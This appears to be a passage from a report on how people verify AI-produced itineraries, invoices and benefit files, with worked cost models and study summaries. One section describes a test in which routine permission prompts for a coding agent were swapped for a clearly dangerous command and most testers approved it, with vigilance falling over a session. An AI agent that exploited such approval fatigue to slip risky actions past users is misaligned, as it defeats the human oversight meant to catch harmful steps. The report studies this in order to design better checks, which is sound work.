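Being able to edit the assistant's plans made no significant difference to how well people's trust matched the quality of the three flawed plans. For each of these plans, only 3% to 21% of the people who could not edit said they distrusted it. One participant found the planning hard and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." People who could edit reported a heavier mental load and less confidence in the results.

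The experiment by He et al. had no group that planned the trip without the assistant. It therefore compares degrees of supervision, and does not show whether people would have met the request more often by choosing the hotels and dates themselves.

### When people say they check

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from self-reports. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025. About 70% of respondents said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did.

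In answer to an open-ended question, about 25% of respondents said they compared the AI's output with other sources, such as a search engine or the websites it had cited. The true share may be higher, since the question did not ask about this specifically. Others said they checked the grammar or tone, which would not reveal a wrong date.

About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that people who wait for something suspicious may skip checking when all the errors are hard to spot. Such people would notice a hotel on the wrong continent but not a museum visit scheduled for a day when the museum is closed.

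Some people who did not check said they used AI only for things that didn't matter. Others said checking would defeat the purpose of saving time. A few had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the results, much as people do when they have other work to do while monitoring automation that performs consistently. The survey covered every use of AI, and people may well check a trip they have paid for more carefully than a birthday poem.

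### Approving the whole plan or each part

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports usage records from the company's coding agent. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action, such as running a command, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

People might approve small requests without reading them but read a full plan. If so, an assistant would do better to ask the user to review the whole itinerary than to ask them to approve the flight, the hotel and the museum visit separately.

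The two rates don't establish this, because they don't come from a controlled comparison. Most single actions are routine, so approving nearly all of them may be right. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want to add something, rather than because they found a mistake. A plan also has more steps to object to. If people objected to 3% of steps, whether shown alone or in a plan, and each objection was independent, they would object to something in about 39% of 16-step plans. The gap could therefore appear even if people read each step of a plan no more carefully than a single request.

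A separate test gives better evidence that people stop reading repeated requests. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the coding agent and replaced one routine request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for replacing such requests with an automatic check. It did not report a comparable test with a faulty plan.

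The better way to check an itinerary also depends on the type of error. Two legs of a trip with an impossible connection can each look fine on separate approval screens, so the reviewer needs to see them together. A wrong flight date is easier to catch when the reviewer sees that single entry side by side with its booking confirmation.

### A three-day trip with four faults

An invented trip shows how the fault and the way of working interact. A director who uses a wheelchair is visiting two cities from Monday to Wednesday. Software has produced an itinerary from the booking confirmations and its own suggestions, and it contains four faults:

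- The flight home is booked for Wednesday evening, but the itinerary lists it on Thursday evening.
- The director is due to visit a museum on Tuesday morning, when it is closed.
- On Tuesday afternoon, a train arrives at 1:05 and the next one leaves at 1:20 from a station across the city.
- The restaurant for Monday's dinner has steps at the entrance and no ramp.

The table rates how likely each of three ways of working would be to expose each fault. The ratings are based on reasoning, not data. Copying means typing every entry into the calendar, from a confirmation if there is one and otherwise from the software's suggestion. Building means choosing and looking up each part of the trip oneself. Reading means going through the finished itinerary without opening anything else.

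| Fault | Copying | Building | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight a day late | Likely | Likely | Possible |
| Closed museum | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Impossible connection | Possible | Likely | Likely |
| No step-free access | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |

The flight error is the strongest example in favor of copying. The flight is on Wednesday, and an assistant who types the details from the confirmation has to look at the date. Someone planning the trip would have chosen that flight and arranged the last day around it. Someone who only reads the itinerary sees Thursday, but might notice that the director has no hotel for Wednesday night. If the software had added a hotel night to match the wrong date, the itinerary would look consistent and the reader would probably miss the error. An assistant who copied the flight from the itinerary instead of the confirmation would also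 miss it.

Neither typing nor reading "museum, Tuesday, 10:00" gives anyone a reason to wonder whether the museum is open. A person planning the visit would probably find out when they went to the museum's website for tickets or opening hours. Someone who planned the trip from memory would be no more likely to notice a closure than someone who only read the itinerary.

The connection is easier to spot on the page because the two times appear close together and 15 minutes looks tight. Whoever builds the trip has to know when the first train arrives to pick the second, but could still overlook the change of station. An assistant who copies the times sees both, but one at a time, and people can copy accurately without thinking about the content.

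The steps at the restaurant are the hardest fault to find, because the itinerary does not mention them. This kind of fault was also GPT-5.6's most common in the tests by Qi and colleagues. The assistant could find the steps using any of the three ways of working, but only if they thought to ask about access. Building the itinerary gives them the most chances to ask, because they have to choose each place. But the participant who overlooked a friend's allergy was also choosing places. It probably helps more here to know the director well than to be familiar with the itinerary.

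An assistant planning a trip for a wheelchair user has to check the whole route as well as the front door. *OPENPATH* (2026), a paper on planning accessible trips, explains that every station, elevator and entrance along the way must be accessible. One broken elevator can make an otherwise accessible route useless. *MAP* (2026), a test of AI advice on accessible places, notes that access information changes over time, so an assistant can't safely rely on having checked the same restaurant last year.

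Building a plan comes out best in the table, but it takes longer. Participants in the study by Huang and colleagues spent an average of 17.5 minutes planning a one-day walk by their usual methods, while local experts took about nine minutes to rate a finished plan. The comparison is loose, because the experts already knew the area and had links to look things up. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed fault would be. Much of the advantage of building comes from looking things up, which someone reading a finished plan can also do, for example by checking the opening hours on the museum's website.

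## Ways to catch errors when software fills in the record

Checking entries takes time, so an office has to decide which ones are worth checking. Typing everything by hand may cost too much, and approving everything unread may let too many errors through. The right compromise depends on how much harm the errors would do.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 invoices contain source errors, such as duplicate bills. An assistant who types the entries catches eight of these but adds 10 entry errors that stay in the ledger, which leaves 2 + 10 = 12 errors. An assistant who reviews automated entries catches four source errors, and three entry errors remain, which leaves 6 + 3 = 9.

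Automation does better if every error costs the same. But if a missed source error costs ten times as much as a slip, typing costs the equivalent of 2 × 10 + 10 = 30 slips and automation 6 × 10 + 3 = 63. The two methods break even when

2r + 10 = 6r + 3, so r = 1.75

where r is the cost of a missed source error divided by the cost of a slip. Above 1.75, typing is better. This result depends on the typist's large lead in catching source errors, which no experiment has established. If the typist caught five instead of eight, the break-even ratio would rise to seven.

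Accounting for labor time can reverse the ranking again. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) divides the time a tool saves by the extra errors it lets through, and calls the result the break-even defect cost. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

If typing an invoice takes two minutes and reviewing one takes 30 seconds, automation saves 1,500 minutes on 1,000 invoices, but it also adds errors equivalent to 33 slips. It saves time overall if a slip takes less than about 45 minutes to correct and a duplicate payment takes less than about seven and a half hours.

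Lijo also models how long a sensible worker would spend checking. More accurate software shortens the checking in this model but doesn't reduce the number of errors missed, until the software is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find does reduce the number missed. If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to fix and ten hours to deal with when missed, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Halving the time to find an error halves that threshold, so the worker has reason to check more. The model has not been tested on people, but it suggests that offices should look for quicker ways to check as well as better software.

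### Automatic consistency checks

The checks that take the least effort need a person's attention only when they find a possible error. Software can compare each new bill with earlier ones from the same supplier, test whether the subtotal and tax add up to the total, and flag an amount far outside the usual range. It can also look for overlapping calendar events.

Each rule has to suit the error it is meant to catch. A check for overlapping calendar entries accepts a flight that lands at 2:10 and a meeting across town at 2:30, so the software also needs to allow for travel time. A search for repeated invoice numbers misses a duplicate bill with a new number. Searching for the same supplier and amount within a month catches it, but also flags a caterer who charges the same price every week.

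In the example above, suppose half of the ten source errors are duplicates and a rule catches them all. If people catch the same shares of the other five as before, the typist misses one and the reviewer misses three. Sorting out all the remaining errors then takes as long as sorting out 20 slips with typing, or 33 with automation. Automation now saves time overall unless a slip takes almost two hours to sort out, compared with 45 minutes before, because the rule catches some errors that the typist would have noticed and the reviewer would have missed.

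Hospitals use similar rules. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes US guidance that recommends check digits in record numbers and warnings about patients with the same name. A check digit is calculated from the other digits, so most typing mistakes produce a number the computer can reject. The guidance rates the evidence for both as medium, which means it rests on common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm.

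A rule can also find errors after they are made. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched for orders that a clinician had cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. Of 223 such events, 170 proved to be orders for the wrong patient. The researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. An office could search for entries that someone deleted and re-entered under another supplier, although such searches find only mistakes that somebody has already noticed.

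AI can check for inconsistencies that nobody has written a rule for. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. The test did not measure false alarms. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes in research papers, and people confirmed 83% of the problems it reported in a separate set of papers.

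Omissions are hard to catch by improving an AI checker's instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports five kinds of remedy for AI checkers that overlook missing information in medical notes, including new prompts and repeated votes. None made the checkers good enough to use. A fixed rule may work better when the office knows what should be there, such as a hotel for every night away.

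### A simulation of AI review in food assistance

The US government's food assistance program, SNAP, shows how such checks might work with human reviewers. From October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The rate is based on the amount of money overpaid or underpaid. States can have experienced staff recheck cases before paying, but they can't recheck every case.

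*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, November 2026) simulated three ways to choose what to check. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and staff search the riskiest ones. In AI review, a language model reads each file and flags specific discrepancies. In combined review, staff check all the flags first, then search cases that have none.

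Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above the threshold, combined review brought 26 below it, risk-based review 25 and AI review 19. Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

No AI actually read a case file. The errors came from real government audits, and the risk model made real predictions from past cases, but the AI's flags and the reviewers' corrections were simulated. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be right. The other main assumptions also favored flags:

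| | Checking one flag | Searching one part of a case |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 80% | 50% |

The sevenfold difference in cost depends heavily on these numbers. Risk-based review costs 2.8 times as much as combined review if a search succeeds 80% of the time, and 3.5 times as much if a search takes five minutes. Even five minutes may be too long, because experienced staff in a state case study that Chohlas-Wood cites checked two kinds of income in under five minutes per case. The simulation's pattern suggests a ratio of a little under two at 2.5 minutes per search. Combined review would still be cheaper, but by much less. The labor costs also exclude the cost of building the AI system.

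How many places AI review can help depends on which errors are visible in the file. The simulation assumed that an AI could spot a wage that differs from the pay stub, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. With a narrower list of visible errors, AI review alone brought 14 places below the threshold, and with a broader list it brought all 27 below. When the AI flagged only 60% of visible errors, about what the checker of research papers achieved, the totals fell to 17 for AI review and 25 for combined review.

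The simulation also shows the danger of checking only the flagged part of a case. Under combined review, staff did not search flagged cases for other errors, which was one reason Washington, D.C., just missed the target. When staff also searched the unflagged parts of those cases, all 27 places reached the target, though usually at a higher cost. An assistant who corrects a flagged amount on a bill may likewise miss that the bill is also a duplicate.

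### Typing only the critical fields

An office can keep some manual entry without typing every field. The assistant could type the amount and the supplier's bank account from the invoice before seeing the software's entries, and the computer could then compare the two. This is double entry for the fields where a mistake would cost the most, and it also makes the assistant open the invoice.

In the closest large test, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 hospital clinicians to three groups and studied wrong-patient orders across 901,776 ordering sessions. Before ordering, one group had to click to confirm the patient's identity, another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age, and a third did neither. Clicking reduced the odds of an apparent wrong-patient order by 16%, and typing reduced them by 40%.

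This is good evidence that typing a few details can work better than clicking to confirm them. However, the clinicians were checking that they had the right patient, not comparing an automated value with a document. The study also counted only orders that clinicians cancelled and placed again, so it left out mistakes they never noticed.

Typing the details added 6.6 seconds to each session in that trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*. Columbia University puts the usual rate at 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. At one order per session, typing would take about 183 hours per 100,000 orders and prevent about 23 errors, or roughly eight hours per error prevented. That may be a good use of time for a drug order or a large payment, but not for checking the spelling of a hotel's name.

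If typing two fields takes 15 seconds per invoice, it adds 250 minutes for every 1,000 invoices. In the invented office, this would use up a sixth of the time that automation saved.

### Deciding before the suggestion appears

Some entries require judgment, such as the expense category for a catering bill. The assistant could choose a category before seeing the software's choice. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

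In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and, for each, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see the suggestion.

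| | AI suggestion wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% correct | 42% correct |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% correct | 56% correct |
| Forcing features | 27% correct | 57% correct |

The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The forcing features helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people still did much better without any AI on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed. By a rough calculation, when the AI was right, people with the forcing features were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion immediately. If the gain when the AI was wrong and the loss when it was right are both real, the features would improve accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. So they would suit difficult categories better than amounts that the software almost always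 reads correctly.

The three features did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong suggestions.

A later experiment gives weaker support for forcing people to think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. After a first look, some participants had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

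People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who considered a changed step, but not significantly fewer than people who did neither. Doing both brought no clear benefit. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than doing neither. Everyone saw the AI's work before answering the questions, so the experiment did not test whether it helps to decide before seeing that work. The results suggest that adding a question to an approval screen may achieve little.

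### Putting the evidence beside the entry

Showing the source next to an entry makes the entry quicker to check. An approval screen could show an image of the amount on the invoice, along with the supplier's last three bills. The image would help the approver spot a wrong amount, and the earlier bills might help them spot a duplicate.

*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* covers more than 2.5 million orders for 71,851 patients. Clinicians placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when the record displayed the patient's photograph, which added no step to their work. The researchers did not assign photographs at random, so other differences between patients may explain part of the result.

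A source is different from an explanation written by the software. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research showing that explanations stop people from accepting wrong advice only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public who saw wrong AI suggestions made more wrong decisions than those without AI, whether the suggestion came alone, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. Highlighting can direct a reader to the wrong passage.

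The evidence on confidence scores is also mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which scores helped people match their trust to the AI's reliability. But in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, telling people when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference.

A misleading score could cause a reviewer to miss errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in AI-written briefs. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when Lijo told it the true error rate, but it let one through in 22.5% of the briefs when Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were. The experiment involved no people, but a human assistant who believed an inflated score would also have reason to check less.

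### Planting known errors

A manager can test reviewers' attention by adding errors on purpose. Airports do this with security officers by inserting fake images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. When an officer flags a suspected item, the system immediately shows whether it was one of these fakes.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 officers over four years. Officers who detected more of the fakes also detected more of the real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they detected a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so a score of 90% on the fakes does not mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats.

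Planted errors have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six planted images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the other items in a tray. They estimated that removing such flaws would raise the share of planted images missed only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A fake invoice might similarly be easier to recognize if its supplier had never billed the company before.

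Planting errors can also keep people alert by making errors less rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the real images. The researchers mixed in practice images with immediate feedback and varied the share that showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images when the share was 50% than when it was 20%.

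Having more people look at each image may not be enough. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, individuals missed 51% of the cancerous cells when only one image in ten contained them. A majority vote of seven people did slightly worse, because most people made the same mistake.

An office can also use planted errors to estimate how many real errors remain. If an assistant catches 70% of the planted errors and finds seven real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, so about three remain. This works only if the planted errors are of the same kinds as the real ones and as hard to find. For example, an assistant who catches planted typing mistakes might still miss a duplicate bill.

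Judging one person also takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 images per officer for a score good enough for rough comparisons, and more for decisions about individuals. An assistant who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 46% and 88%. At ten planted errors a month, reaching 100 would take ten months. The office also has to make sure that it never pays a planted bill, and that rewards for finding errors don't lead to many false alarms, as they did in Klein's experiment.

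### Doing some entries by hand

An assistant could enter a random 50 of the 1,000 invoices without seeing the software's version. This would take an extra 75 minutes, at a minute and a half each, and would keep the assistant in practice. Comparing the two versions would show how often they differed. If the software got none of the 50 wrong, its true error rate would probably be below about 6%, which is too rough an estimate to show whether very good software had become slightly worse.

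No office trial seems to have tested whether such practice helps people catch errors in the remaining entries. The experience of the accounting firm that lost its knowledge of fixed assets suggests that the practice should include choosing categories and reconciling accounts as well as copying amounts. Someone who plans one trip a month without AI would practice checking opening hours and connections, but would still need to check the itineraries AI plans.

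### Matching the remedy to the error

The table lists the anomalies each remedy could help with. These are inferences from how the remedies work, because few of the studies compared the remedies or tested all three kinds of anomaly.

| Remedy | Entry errors | Source errors | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Unusual amounts, wrong totals | Duplicate bills | Overlaps, short connections |
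| Typing critical fields | Wrong amounts, dates or accounts | Only if the person notices while reading | Rarely |
| Deciding first | Wrong categories | Sometimes | When choosing between plans |
| Evidence beside the entry | Differences from the source | Duplicates, if earlier bills appear too | Clashes, if nearby events appear too |
| Planted errors | Kinds that the office plants | Kinds that the office plants | Kinds that the office plants |
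| Periodic work by hand | Software errors in the sample | Those the person notices in the sample | When the work includes planning |

A remedy that looks good in the table can fail if it interferes with people's work. Earlier US guidance advised clinicians to open only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. Weatherford and colleagues report that a randomized trial and several other studies found no reduction in errors. Clinicians said they got around the limit by using colleagues' log-ins or giving orders verbally. The new guidance drops the limit. Hospital staff have also defeated barcode checks by scanning a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside.

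Adding another check can also make the first person less careful. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) cites interviews in which clinicians described growing tired of clicking through screens, and one relied on the pharmacist to catch mistakes made in a hurry. An assistant who knows a manager will look at every payment may likewise rely on the manager to catch mistakes.

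The easiest way for an office assistant to avoid typing a critical field from the invoice is to copy the software's value from another screen. The two values will then always match, and the software will seem to make no errors. Planted errors can expose this copying. If the software shows a planted amount of $12,500 for an invoice of $1,250 and the assistant types $12,500, the assistant probably never opened the invoice.
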